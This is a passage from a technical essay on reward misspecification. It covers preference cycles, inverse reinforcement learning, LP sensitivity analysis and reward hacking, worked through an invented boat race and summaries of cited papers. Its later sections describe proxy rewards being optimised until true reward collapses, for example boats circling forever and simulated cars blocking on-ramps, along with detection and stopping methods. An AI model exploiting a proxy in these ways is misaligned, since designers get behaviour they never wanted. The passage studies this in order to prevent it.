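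### When the class of rewards is too narrow

The harbour master's wish in the buoy example is reasonable, so the fault is in the kind of reward we allowed. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, solves the same task with two rewards and a lower limit on each. Every right-hand pass earns 1 on the first reward and −1 on the second, and the limits are 2 and −8, so the discounted number of right-hand passes must be between 2 and 8. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this number is 0 for LL, 10 for RR, and about 4.7 and 5.3 for the acceptable policies.

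This works for deterministic policies, but a boat that tosses a coin at every buoy averages 5 right-hand passes and also meets both limits. Limits on expected counts cannot exclude it, because a coin toss between LL and RR gives the same counts as one between LR and RL. A single reward fails for the same reason. Miura shows that one reward with a threshold can separate good policies from bad ones only if no mixture of the good ones has the same counts as a mixture of the bad ones.

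Another repair is to let the reward depend on the past. Giving one point for each pass on the opposite side from the last would make exactly the right boats optimal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) helps to explain when memory is enough. It gives five axioms that preferences over histories satisfy if and only if a Markov reward can represent them, with a discount that may vary from step to step. The first four are the classical axioms of expected utility, including transitivity (if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C). These four alone guarantee a reward that may depend on the whole history. The fifth implies that adding the same first step to two histories can shrink the difference in value between them but cannot reverse it.

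The buoy task breaks only the fifth axiom, because right is better after left and vice versa. Cyclic preferences break transitivity, and letting the reward depend on history doesn't help with those.

### The zero reward fits everything

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations, usually by requiring the demonstrated policy to do at least as well as every alternative. These constraints use $\ge$ rather than $>$, so a reward of zero everywhere satisfies all of them, whatever the demonstrators did. A solver given the buoy requirements in this form would report them as feasible.

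Conflicts appear only with a margin. If each difference must be at least 1, the two requirements at the green buoy add up to $0 \ge 2$. Any positive margin works, since rewards can be scaled up to meet it. Excluding only the zero reward is not enough, because any constant reward also makes every policy equally good. For example, Kim and colleagues require the rewards to be non-negative and sum to one, but a constant reward can meet this condition.

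But requiring a margin in every comparison can create false conflicts. If two routes are equally good, one demonstrator may take the first and another the second, and no reward can make each strictly better than the other. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (Yao, Pan and colleagues, 2024) handles this with an elastic relaxation. Its linear program requires each demonstrated action to be at least as good as the alternatives, but lets the margin of 1 shrink for a penalty. The comparisons that keep their full margin are the ones in which the reward can distinguish the actions.

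### Demonstrators with different horizons or skills

Suppose one expert races straight to the finish and another detours and circles forever. If both have a discount factor of 0.95, no single reward can make racing strictly better for the first expert and circling strictly better for the second. But the race's original points explain both behaviours if the first expert's discount factor is 0.9 and the second's is 0.95, because, as before, racing has the higher discounted total at 0.9 and circling has the higher one at 0.95. The conflict arose because the analyst assumed that both experts plan equally far ahead.

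Yao and colleagues study experts who share a reward but have different, unknown discount factors. In one of their models, the experts choose better actions more often rather than always choosing the best one, so the frequencies of their actions give equations for the reward. Each extra expert adds an equation for every state and action but only one unknown per state, which makes it harder to fit all the experts' actions with the wrong discount factors.

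The experiments covered three small domains with three experts each, searching over discount factors in steps of 0.01. Only the true discount factors allowed a reward that reproduced all three experts' behaviour. With two experts in the simplest domain, every pair of discount factors tested had a reward that fit, and about 40 percent of those rewards generalised poorly to new tasks. When there are few demonstrators, a lack of conflict is therefore weak evidence that the assumptions are right. The result with three experts also depends on knowing their action probabilities exactly. In practice, the method has to accept an approximate match, so more rewards count as fitting.

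Kim and colleagues allow for demonstrators who make mistakes. Each demonstrator $k$ has a declared limit $\epsilon_k$ on how far their return falls short of the best possible. The method enforces this limit with a linear constraint, which requires $\sum_s \mu(s)V(s)$ to exceed the demonstrator's return by at most $\epsilon_k$, where $V$ gives the ceilings from the dual program. This is enough because the sum is never below the best return. (With the paper's normalised counts, the sum also has a factor of $1-\gamma$.) The method keeps the rewards that satisfy every demonstrator's constraint.

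The constant reward always satisfies these constraints, so the set is never empty. If someone wrongly declares a poor demonstrator to be nearly perfect, the method may exclude the true reward without reporting a conflict. Among the remaining rewards, Kim and colleagues choose the one that puts the average demonstrator furthest ahead of a weak baseline policy. The size of that lead could serve as a warning, since a lead of zero would mean that no allowed reward ranks the average demonstrator above the baseline.

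When the declared limits are sound, keeping each demonstrator's constraint separate works better than pooling the data. In one experiment, agents crossed a grid with 20 shortcuts, and each demonstrator knew only one of them. With separate constraints, the best policy's shortfall under the learned reward fell from 0.389 to 0.043 as the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20. With a standard method that fits one reward to the pooled demonstrations, it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. Such methods tend to give high rewards to whatever demonstrators do often, including their shared mistakes.

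### Preference cycles

Comparisons between behaviours produce the simplest conflicts. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, a reward that fits these preferences must satisfy $r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A)$. Adding the three inequalities gives $0 > 0$, and dropping any one of them removes the contradiction, so the cycle is an IIS. Conversely, every IIS that contains only strict comparisons like these is a cycle.

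A group can have cyclic preferences even if each member is consistent, which is known as the Condorcet paradox. Suppose a third of the judges rank the options race, detour, circle from best to worst, a third rank them detour, circle, race, and a third rank them circle, race, detour. Then two-thirds prefer race to detour, two-thirds prefer detour to circle, and two-thirds prefer circle to race. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, without ties, a reward can match every majority preference if and only if those preferences contain no such cycle.

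If people have compared every pair, it is enough to look for cycles of three. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a cycle. If A beats C, then A, C and D form a cycle. The same argument shortens any longer cycle.

Liu and colleagues also show that the probability of a cycle approaches one as the number of responses grows, if at least three judges draw their rankings at random from a broad family of distributions. Real judges may agree more than this, especially when some responses are plainly bad. A cycle may also be harmless, because if one response beats all the others, a cycle among the rest doesn't affect which is best.

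Economists study a similar problem in shopping data. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when another costs no more, the choice reveals a preference for the first. The Houtman–Maks index is the largest share of a shopper's purchases that is consistent with maximising some utility function. It measures the relative size of the maximum feasible subset discussed earlier in connection with repairs. By analogy, a cycle of three comparisons has an index of two-thirds.

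Like finding the smallest repair, computing the index is NP-hard. He and Hu (2026), in *Revisiting the Houtman-Maks Index*, speed up the exact calculation with a compact test for consistency. With $n$ purchases, the test looks for a number $\phi_i$ for each purchase such that $\phi_j - \phi_i$ is at most

- $-1/(n+1)$ if basket $j$ was cheaper than basket $i$ when the shopper bought $i$,
- $0$ if the two cost the same,
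- $n/(n+1)$ if $j$ was more expensive.

Around any cycle, the differences on the left add up to zero. If every basket in the cycle was affordable and at least one was cheaper, the limits add up to less than zero, a contradiction. A single unaffordable basket removes the contradiction, because its limit of $n/(n+1)$ outweighs those of the other steps, of which there are at most $n-1$. The small margin is needed here too, because otherwise setting every $\phi_i$ to zero would always satisfy the limits. An integer program then adds an on-off variable for each purchase and keeps as many purchases as possible.

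### How a fitted reward model hides a cycle

Developers who train language models on human comparisons rarely look for cycles. They usually fit a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each response a score and assumes that people prefer A to B with probability

$$\Pr(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}.$$

Fitting finds the scores that make the observed comparisons most likely. It always returns an answer, or at least approaches one, because the model gives every possible choice some probability.

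For the three equal groups of judges, the best fit gives racing, the detour and circling the same score, as it would if every judge had tossed a coin. A developer who looked only at the scores would see three equally good behaviours. The average loss (the negative log-likelihood per comparison) is 0.693, but a model that can set each pair's probability separately can get as low as 0.637.

Now suppose the groups make up 40, 30 and 30 percent of the judges, in the same order. The majorities still form a cycle, and 60 percent prefer circling to racing. But the Bradley–Terry fit ranks racing first and predicts that 57 percent prefer racing to circling. When people compare every pair equally often, the fit matches only each behaviour's total share of wins, so it doesn't show the cycle. A developer has to compare the predictions with the observed votes for each pair to find it.

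*Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) similarly warns that choosing the behaviour with the highest average win rate hides the lack of consensus. Nash learning from human feedback instead trains a policy, without using scores, to win pairwise votes against any rival policy. With three equal groups, the policy would choose each behaviour a third of the time. This represents the disagreement more faithfully, but a designer might prefer to know about it and settle it.

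### Noise or disagreement

A cycle could also come from judges who choose carelessly. Repeating the comparisons helps distinguish careless choices from a stable conflict. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) had seven language models repeatedly compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes.

If inconsistencies were only noise around one ordering, the preferences should satisfy a stronger form of transitivity. When A beats B and B beats C at least half the time, A should beat C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. In nearly all cases, the choices violated this by more than noise could explain, and the effect persisted when the wording and the order of the options were held fixed. In one example, a model asked whom a runaway car should hit chose a male athlete over a male executive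 and the executive over an old woman, but strongly favored hitting the old woman over the athlete.

A mixture of several Bradley–Terry orderings often predicted new choices better than a single one. Chawla and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the models contain several coherent sets of preferences. This interpretation calls for some caution, because uncertain knowledge can apparently produce the same pattern. On a factual task, the fit for one model used the equivalent of nearly five orderings of US cities by population, although only one ordering is correct.

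Pairwise comparisons can also contain too little information to show who disagrees. If half the judges rank race, detour, circle and the other half rank them in reverse, every pairwise vote splits evenly, as it would if everyone chose at random. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that comparisons of two responses cannot in general identify the different types of judges, and that rankings of three or more are necessary. Mixture models avoid this limitation by assuming a particular form for each type's choices.

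A simpler safeguard is to record who made each comparison. If each judge is consistent and only the pooled data contain cycles, the judges disagree, and deleting comparisons until a reward fits would overrule some of them. If one judge's comparisons form a cycle that disappears when the judge repeats them, the cycle was probably noise. If it persists, the judge may be using different standards for different pairs, such as speed for one and safety for another, and no reward that gives each behaviour a single score can fit all of those comparisons.

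### Turning a known reward into a short test

The same inequalities can check whether an agent has learned what its designer wants. *Value Alignment Verification* (Brown, Schneider and colleagues, 2021) uses the designer's known reward to compare optimal actions with worse ones. Each comparison defines a half-space of rewards that rank the two actions correctly. If an agent's reward is in all of these half-spaces, every policy that is optimal under the agent's reward is also optimal under the designer's.

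In the boat race with $\gamma = 0.95$, suppose the designer wants boats to race, and to leave the lagoon at once if they are ever in it. Let $w$ be the agent's reward for each action. Two comparisons are enough:

$$\text{leave now, not after a lap:}\quad 0.05\,w_{\text{leave}} - w_{\text{circle}} > 0$$

$$\text{race, not detour and leave:}\quad w_{\text{race}} - w_{\text{detour}} - 0.95\,w_{\text{leave}} > 0$$

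An agent that learned the original points passes the second test, because 10 is more than 9.5, but fails the first, because 0.5 is less than 1. A third test, whether racing beats a detour with one lap, would be redundant. Its inequality is the second plus 0.95 times the first, so any agent that passes those two also passes the third. A linear program can find redundant tests by minimising the left side of one inequality subject to the others. If the left side cannot go below zero, that test is redundant.

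This can make tests very short. Brown and colleagues needed only two questions for a small grid with an island and water. In a driving simulator, one test achieved perfect accuracy with six of the 100 comparisons they had collected from a simulated person. A pilot with real people's preferences reached only 72 percent accuracy. If the tester's answers contain a cycle, the half-spaces have no point in common and no agent can pass.

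The inequalities are strict, so an agent with a reward of zero correctly fails the test, because it has no reason to behave well. The guarantee assumes that the agent acts optimally for a reward built from the same features as the designer's, and that its answers reflect that reward. Watching what the agent does in a few states gives weaker evidence, because an agent that randomises its actions could choose a good one during the test and a bad one later.

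## Measuring how sensitive the best behaviour is to reward weights and limits

An objective can be bounded, feasible and consistent with the evidence and still have the wrong weights. Sensitivity analysis measures how much each number in the program can change before the best policy changes. The designer should first check the numbers for which a small change would alter the policy.

The examples below use the boat race with $\gamma = 0.99$. Racing straight to the finish earns 10 points, detouring and leaving at once earns 9.9, and detouring and circling forever earns 99, so the best policy is to circle.

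### How far each weight can move

Ranging varies one coefficient of the objective at a time, with the others fixed, to find the interval in which the current solution stays optimal. In the boat race, this only requires comparing the three corners of the triangle.

| Points for | Now | Circling stays optimal while the value is |
|---|---|---|
| race | 10 | at most 99 |
| detour | 0 | at least −89 |
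| circle | 1 | at least 10/99, or about 0.101 |
| leave | 10 | at most 100 |

A larger program has too many corners to compare, but the dual gives some of the ranges directly. The ceilings are $V_{\text{start}} = 99$ and $V_{\text{lagoon}} = 100$. If the best policy never takes an action, the reward for that action can rise without changing the policy until the action's value reaches its state's ceiling. The reward for racing can therefore rise by 89 points, and the reward for leaving by 90. For actions the policy does take, the solver has to compute how the ceilings would move.

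The designer can use the intervals to see how large a repair has to be. Racing becomes optimal only if a lap is worth at most 10/99 of a point, so halving the value of a lap, or dividing it by nine, would still leave circling optimal. The intervals also show that no plausible slip in a single number explains the behaviour. If the designer had entered 10 points for racing when they meant 12, correcting the mistake would not stop the circling.

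Each interval assumes that the other numbers stay fixed. If racing is worth 60 points and a lap half a point, each value is within its interval, but circling is now worth 49.5 points, so racing is the best policy. Xu and Burer (2015), in *Robust Sensitivity Analysis of the Optimal Value of Linear Programming*, let coefficients and limits vary together within a bounded convex set, and define the best and worst optimal values over that set. Suppose that finishing by either route is worth between 8 and 12 points, and a lap between 0.05 and 0.15. The optimal value then lies between 8 and 14.85. Racing gives the lower value and circling the upper one, so the designer should look at the policies as well as the values.

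*Sensitivity Analysis and Uncertainty in Linear Programming* warns that routine sensitivity analysis has shortcomings that contradict conventional wisdom. One difficulty is that a range describes the best policy for a known reward value. If a lap might be worth either 0.05 or 0.15, racing is best at 0.05 and circling at 0.15, but the designer has to choose a policy before finding out which value is right. Racing earns 10 either way, while circling earns 4.95 or 14.85, and a range doesn't show whether that gamble is acceptable.

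### What a limit is worth

Suppose the organisers leave the points alone and instead cap the expected discounted number of laps at $c$. A boat that circles forever makes 99 discounted laps, so each extra lap in the cap allows another 1/99 of the boats to do so. Each of those boats gains 99 points and gives up the 10 for racing. The best score is therefore

$$10 + \tfrac{89}{99}\,c \quad \text{for } 0 \le c \le 99,$$

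and it stays at 99 for any higher cap. The shadow price of the cap is 89/99, or about 0.90 points per lap, until $c$ reaches 99, and zero after that.

The optimal dual solution contains these prices, as the textbook chapter *Duality Theory and Sensitivity Analysis* explains, so the solver finds them without extra computation. The ceilings are also shadow prices, so one more boat starting in the lagoon would add $V_{\text{lagoon}} = 100$ points to the total. *Spawn Freely, Act Sparingly* derives shadow prices for the risk and computing budgets of its trees of language-model agents.

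To a factory manager, the shadow price of labour is the most that an extra hour is worth. When the reward itself is in doubt, a shadow price seems more useful as a measure of how strongly the reward still favours the behaviour that a limit prevents. If the reward already favoured what the organisers want, the cap on laps would have a shadow price of zero, because allowing more laps would not increase the best achievable reward. A shadow price of 0.90, when each lap earns a reward of 1, means that only the cap is preventing more laps and that the reward still favours circling almost as strongly as before.

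At $c = 2$ the best score is about 11.8, and the best policy sends about 2 percent of boats on the detour, where they circle forever, while the other 98 percent race. Having every boat make two laps and then finish, as an organiser might expect, would do worse because all the boats would finish late. The limit applies only to the average, so it allows a small share of boats to fail completely.

To limit every run, the designer has to add a lap counter to the state and remove the option to circle after the second lap. The best policy then sends every boat through the lagoon for two laps, which earns about 11.7 points, so this limit doesn't repair the reward either.

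A fine of 89/99 of a point per lap can replace the cap. It leaves each lap worth 10/99 of a point, the threshold from ranging. At that fine, racing, circling and every mixture of the two earn 10 points, so the fine alone cannot select the mixture with 2 percent of boats in the lagoon. Developers who train neural networks under such limits face a related problem because they must estimate the multiplier while the policy is still changing.

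### When the solver's report misleads

At $c = 99$ the best policy just reaches the cap. Loosening the cap gains nothing, while tightening it loses 89/99 of a point per lap. Every multiplier between 0 and 89/99 solves the dual, and the solver returns one of them. This is degeneracy, which occurs when more constraints meet at a corner than are needed to define it. An organiser who saw a multiplier of zero might wrongly conclude that the cap doesn't matter, and one who saw 0.90 might pay to raise it for no gain.

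The reported intervals have the same weakness. Many solvers describe a corner by a basis, the set of variables that the equations determine once all the others are set to zero. A degenerate corner has several bases, and an interval computed from one of them may be only part of the true interval. *Sensitivity analysis in linear programming: just be careful!* (1997) describes the problems that standard software can cause. It also presents two alternatives to the basis approach. One uses optimal values, and the other uses the optimal partition, which records which variables can be positive in some optimal solution. For a single doubtful limit, the simplest check is to solve the program twice more, with the limit slightly higher and slightly lower.

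### The angle between two rewards

Ranging shows that behaviour changes suddenly when a weight crosses a threshold. Karwowski and colleagues explain this change geometrically and connect it to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

A reward is a direction in the space that contains the polytope of feasible occupancy measures. Some parts of a reward, such as potential-based shaping, don't affect how policies compare. Karwowski and colleagues remove those parts by projecting the reward onto the directions in which feasible occupancy measures can vary, then measure the angle between the projected proxy and true rewards. The angle is zero exactly when the two rewards rank all policies identically.

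Suppose the true reward in the boat race is 10 points for finishing by either route and nothing for laps. The proxy also gives some points for each lap.

| Proxy's points per lap | Angle to the true reward | Best policy under the proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 19° | race |
| 0.10 | 60° | race |
| 0.12 | 79° | circle forever |
| 1 | 146° | circle forever |

The angle grows smoothly with the value of a lap. The optimum stays at the racing corner until the angle reaches about 61 degrees, where a lap is worth 10/99, and then jumps to the circling corner. Because the objective is linear, points between the two corners are optimal only at this threshold, where they tie with both corners.

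Training moves through the polytope gradually, and Karwowski and colleagues approximate its path by steepest ascent, which always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest. From an interior point, the path first runs parallel to the projected proxy. If the angle is below 90 degrees, the true reward must rise along this stretch. When the path reaches the polytope's boundary, it has to turn and run along the boundary, and the new direction may lower the true reward. The same can happen at each later turn.

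The boat race shows the whole pattern at 0.12 points per lap. A boat that chooses at random in both states earns 9.90 true points. Steepest ascent first replaces boats that detour and leave with boats that race, until 99.2 percent race and the rest circle forever. The true reward has then risen slightly, to 9.92, and a developer who inspected the boats would find almost nothing wrong. But no boat leaves the lagoon any more, so the path has hit an edge of the triangle. It turns and follows that edge towards the circling corner, and the proxy rises to 11.88 while the true reward falls to zero.

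With one point per lap, the angle is above 90 degrees and the true reward falls from the start. This proxy is worse, but early testing would be more likely to expose it.

To measure how common such reversals are, Karwowski and colleagues trained agents in small grids, grids with a cliff, random MDPs and tree-shaped MDPs, varying the size, the discount and the share of rewards equal to zero. In each run they drew a true reward and a second reward at random, mixed them in different proportions to make ten proxies, and optimised each proxy with increasing pressure. The true reward peaked and then fell in 19.3 percent of the 30,400 data points. The effect was weaker for agents with shorter horizons. The percentage describes random mixtures of random rewards, so it cannot be applied to rewards that people design, whose errors may be smaller but are less likely to be random.

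### Stopping before the turn

If a developer can bound the angle, the same geometry shows when to stop training. Suppose the true reward is at most $\theta$ away from the proxy, and the next step of training makes an angle $\varphi$ with the proxy. In the worst case the two angles add up, and the step lowers the true reward if $\varphi + \theta$ exceeds 90 degrees. That is the same as $\cos\varphi < \sin\theta$. The rule is therefore to stop at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

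$$\frac{J_1(\pi_{i+1}) - J_1(\pi_i)}{\lVert x_{i+1} - x_i \rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert M R_1 \rVert,$$

where $J_1$ is the proxy return, $x_i$ the occupancy measure of $\pi_i$, and $M R_1$ the projected proxy. The left side is the proxy reward gained per unit of distance travelled.

For the boat with 0.12 points per lap, the proxy rises by 0.061 per unit of distance on the first stretch and 0.019 along the edge. With the correct angle of 79 degrees, the threshold is 0.060, so training stops at the turn, with 99.2 percent of boats racing. A developer who believed the angle was at most 15 degrees would have used a threshold of 0.016, so training would have continued to the circling corner.

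The most important assumption is the bound on the angle. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that if the bound is wrong, the rule may give no protection in the worst case. Their optimality result also requires the proxy's gain per unit of distance to keep shrinking during training, as it does under steepest ascent. When it doesn't, the rule can stop at a poor point but still avoids a drop in true reward. Using the rule also involves estimating occupancy measures, which takes a lot of computation in large environments.

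In the experiments, the rule prevented every drop. But it stops as soon as any reward within the angle could fall, even if the true reward would have kept rising. Stopping early lost about 10 percent of the true reward on average in random MDPs and about 44 percent in the cliff grids. Some runs ended with more true reward because of the rule, mainly those that would otherwise have had large drops. The rule seems best suited to cases where a drop would be much worse than a mediocre result.

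Karwowski and colleagues also show how to find the policy with the best guaranteed return without following a training path. This policy maximises the proxy return minus a penalty on the part of its occupancy measure that is perpendicular to the projected proxy. The penalty grows with $\tan\theta$.

### Why almost every proxy is hackable

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines what it would mean for a proxy reward to be safe however far training goes. Two rewards are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies that they rank in strictly opposite orders. Otherwise the rewards are unhackable. An unhackable proxy may rank two policies equally when the true reward doesn't, but it never ranks the worse one higher.

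Their main theorem applies to any environment with a finite number of states, all reachable, and a finite number of actions, at least two. Rewards must depend only on the current step, and policies only on the current state. The set of policies must contain an open set, which roughly means that it includes some policy and all sufficiently similar ones. If two rewards are unhackable on such a set, and neither gives every policy in the set the same return, then both rank the policies identically.

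The proof uses the fact that both returns are linear on the polytope. Two flat surfaces pass through a given point of the polytope, one where the proxy return is constant and one where the true return is constant. If the surfaces differ, some nearby policies have a higher proxy return but a lower true return than the policy at that point. If they coincide, the two rewards rank all policies either in the same order or in opposite orders, and opposite orders make the pair hackable.

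Restricting attention to good policies doesn't help, because the policies within any fixed distance of the best proxy return also contain an open set. Requiring policies to be nearly deterministic doesn't help either. But if the set of policies is finite and at least two of them have different counts, every true reward has an unhackable proxy that is not constant and ranks the policies differently from the true reward.

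The boat race with 0.1 points per lap shows both results. Consider the three deterministic behaviours first.

| Behaviour | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| race | 10 | 10 |
| detour and leave | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| detour and circle forever | 9.9 | 0 |

The proxy ties the last two behaviours but never ranks a worse behaviour above a better one, so it is unhackable on this finite set. But if boats can randomise, a policy that races 1 percent of the time and otherwise circles forever scores 9.901 on the proxy, slightly more than detouring and leaving. Its true reward is 0.1, compared with 9.9 for detouring and leaving. Racing is still the best policy under both rewards, but the mixed policy comes within 0.1 points of the best proxy score, so a training run that stopped just short of the optimum could end there.

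Skalse and colleagues give the example of a person who wants a robot to clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and values the rooms equally. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable if the robot either always or never cleans each room. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. If the robot can randomise, the first proxy is hackable too, because it scores a robot that cleans only the attic, one day in ten, above a robot that always cleans only the kitchen.

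The theorem does not show that a hackable proxy will lead to hacking, as Skalse and colleagues point out. Their definition counts any disagreement between the proxy and the true reward, even if it is small or training is unlikely to reach it. It also counts behaviours that the proxy undervalues, which are usually less worrying. An unhackable proxy can still permit some harm. Skalse's doctoral thesis, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), notes that an agent could drift between policies that score equally on the proxy while the true reward falls.

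The thesis therefore considers distances between rewards. A distance $d$ is "sound" if switching to a policy that the proxy ranks at least as high lowers the true return by at most a constant times $d$ times the range of possible true returns. A small distance then guarantees a small loss, whereas hackability is only a yes-or-no property. The angle between projected rewards is closely related to a family of sound distances.

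### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

A distance defined over all policies counts behaviour that nobody would see. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) starts instead from how designers choose proxies. For example, a traffic planner picks average speed as a proxy because, with ordinary drivers, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. The paper calls these drivers' behaviour the base policy. A proxy is $r$-correlated if its rewards have a positive correlation $r$ with the true rewards over the states and actions that the base policy visits. The proxy is hackable if some policy that is optimal for it has a lower true return than the base policy.

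In a traffic simulation, a policy trained to maximise average speed made self-driving cars block the on-ramps. Cars on the motorway moved freely, while those on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never do this, so the correlation between average speed and the intended objective in human driving did not reveal the problem.

A proxy reward can correlate highly with the true reward even when optimizing the proxy fails completely. Suppose that 90 percent of human-steered boats race, and that the others detour and then, at each step in the lagoon, circle or leave with equal probability. With one point per lap, and zeros for the time after a boat has finished, the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of about 0.9995, because laps are rare and earn little next to a finish. The best policy for the proxy still circles forever and earns no true reward, compared with 9.98 for the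 human boats.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound on how much damage such a proxy can do. Write $J$ for the true return and $\tilde J$ for the proxy return, both multiplied by $1-\gamma$, and $\sigma$ and $\tilde\sigma$ for the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. For any policy $\pi$ that takes only actions the base policy sometimes takes in the same states,

$$\frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_{\text{base}})}{\sigma} \ \ge\ \frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{\tilde J(\pi) - \tilde J(\pi_{\text{base}})}{\tilde\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

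Here $\chi^2$ is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' occupancy measures. With $\mu$ denoting the occupancy measure scaled to sum to one, the divergence is the average of $\mu_\pi/\mu_{\text{base}} - 1$ over the state-action pairs that $\pi$ visits. It is large when $\pi$ spends time on pairs that the base policy rarely visits.

The bound comes from splitting the standardised proxy into $r$ times the standardised true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with the true reward. The proxy's gain is then $r$ times the gain in standardised true reward plus the gain in the remainder. The remainder's gain is at most the square-root term, so any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

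For the circling boat, the proxy gain is 0.894 standard deviations and the square-root term is 0.995. The bound allows a true loss of up to 0.100, which equals the actual loss. Multiplying through suggests training on the proxy return minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with $\lambda = \tilde\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}$. Under this objective, the circling boat scores worse than the human boats, so training would not choose it.

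Developers of language models already use a similar penalty, but it usually compares action probabilities rather than occupancy measures. The difference matters in long tasks. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy gave only slightly less insulin than the base policy at each step, but the patient's glucose eventually went far outside the healthy range.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in five environments, and the table gives the median true reward in three of them. In the table's last environment, the true reward was a larger reward model, and the two kinds of comparison are the same because each response counts as a single action.

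| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Glucose (thousands) | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| base policy | −2.28 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| proxy, chi-squared penalty on actions | −1.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| proxy, chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −47.6 | same as above |

The occupancy penalty did better than the action penalty in all four environments where they differ. These figures use the best penalty strength for each method, which can only be chosen using the true reward, and a developer would not normally have that. The theoretical $\lambda$ depends on $r$, which a developer would not normally know either.

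The definition also sets a modest standard, because a proxy that gives a policy slightly better than the base policy is not hackable, even if a much better policy exists. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the definition and proves that its repaired proxy is not hackable under it.

### Small errors about the demonstrator

A reward inferred from demonstrations also depends on the analyst's assumptions about how demonstrators turn a reward into behaviour, including how far ahead they plan. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) asked how far the inferred reward can be from the true one when these assumptions are slightly wrong. They measured this with a distance that is 0 when two rewards rank all policies identically, 1 when the rankings are opposite, and about 0.5 when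 the rewards are nearly unrelated.

| What is slightly wrong | What the analyst can guarantee |
|---|---|
| the demonstrator's discount factor | no distance below 0.5 |
| the probabilities of moving between states | no distance below 0.5 |
| the observed policy itself | no distance below 1 |
| how noisily the demonstrator chooses | the correct ranking of policies |

The first two rows hold for all the standard models of demonstrators, however small the error, as long as actions affect what happens next. The third row holds for any model in which behaviour varies continuously with the reward. The last row holds for the standard models of noisy choice.

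Potential-based shaping explains the result for discounts. Suppose the demonstrators always race and have a discount factor of 0.98, but the analyst assumes 0.99. A reward of 10 points for finishing and 0 for a lap explains their behaviour. The same reward with 99 points added for the detour, 1 subtracted per lap and 100 subtracted for leaving the lagoon explains it equally well, because at 0.99 these adjustments cancel on every route. At 0.98 they don't cancel, and circling forever earns $99 - 49 = 50$ points, compared with 10 for racing. An agent trained on the adjusted reward with the demonstrators' real discount factor would therefore circle.

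The result for the observed policy has a similar cause. Suppose a reward consists almost entirely of a shaping bonus, plus a tiny preference for racing. Reversing that preference reverses the ranking of all policies but hardly changes a noisy demonstrator's behaviour. An analyst who estimates that behaviour from a limited number of runs could easily infer the wrong sign for the preference.

These are worst cases. An algorithm that favoured simple rewards would probably not infer a bonus of 99 points for a detour. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out such rewards in advance could avoid some of the problem, as long as the true reward stays among the candidates. Comparing several demonstrators can also help. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, only the right discount factors fitted all three experts.

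Some error is almost certain, though. The article *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024), which shares its title with the thesis, lists evidence that people discount the future hyperbolically rather than at a constant rate, and that they are often sensitive to risk. Most methods assume neither. The article also cites experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a wrong model of the demonstrator caused large errors in the inferred reward, and a better model reduced them. An analyst can test for this by inferring the reward again with slightly different discount factors and checking whether the best policy changes.

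### Terms that nobody included

Ranging varies the terms in the objective, so it gives no information about omitted terms. The CoastRunners boat, for example, caught fire as it circled, but the invented race doesn't include fires, so its ranges and shadow prices would be the same even if every lap set a boat alight. The angle $\theta$ and the correlation $r$ do depend on omitted terms, but a developer has to estimate them by comparing the proxy with the true reward, perhaps through expert judgment. An expert who sees only boats that race will miss the fires and underestimate the angle.

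Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorems suggest that omitting attributes from an objective can cause unlimited damage, so even many wide sensitivity ranges are poor evidence that the objective is sound.

Ranging becomes useful again once somebody has thought of the missing term. The designer can add the term with a weight of zero and calculate how large the weight must be before the best policy changes. Suppose one lap in a thousand ends in a fire that the crew puts out at once, so the boat can carry on. Racing becomes optimal when the penalty for a fire reaches about 899 points, roughly the reward for 90 finishes. The designer may have no idea how many points to deduct for a fire, but can probably say whether a fire is worse than missing 90 finishes.

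## Testing learned reward models for unbounded and unsupported scores

The rewards in the earlier examples were short lists of points. Developers of language models usually train with a reward model instead, a neural network that learns from human comparisons to score responses. Its score depends on up to billions of learned numbers, none of which stands for a lap or a finish, so a developer would learn little from ranging them one at a time. But they can still ask whether the score can grow without limit, and whether it can be high for inputs unlike the training data.

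### Rays of a ReLU network

A neural network passes its input through layers of units, each of which computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and adds a constant, its bias. Many networks then apply the function $\text{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Once we know which units are positive, the rest of the calculation is linear. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) uses the fact that such a network divides its input space into finitely many flat-sided regions and follows a single linear formula in each.

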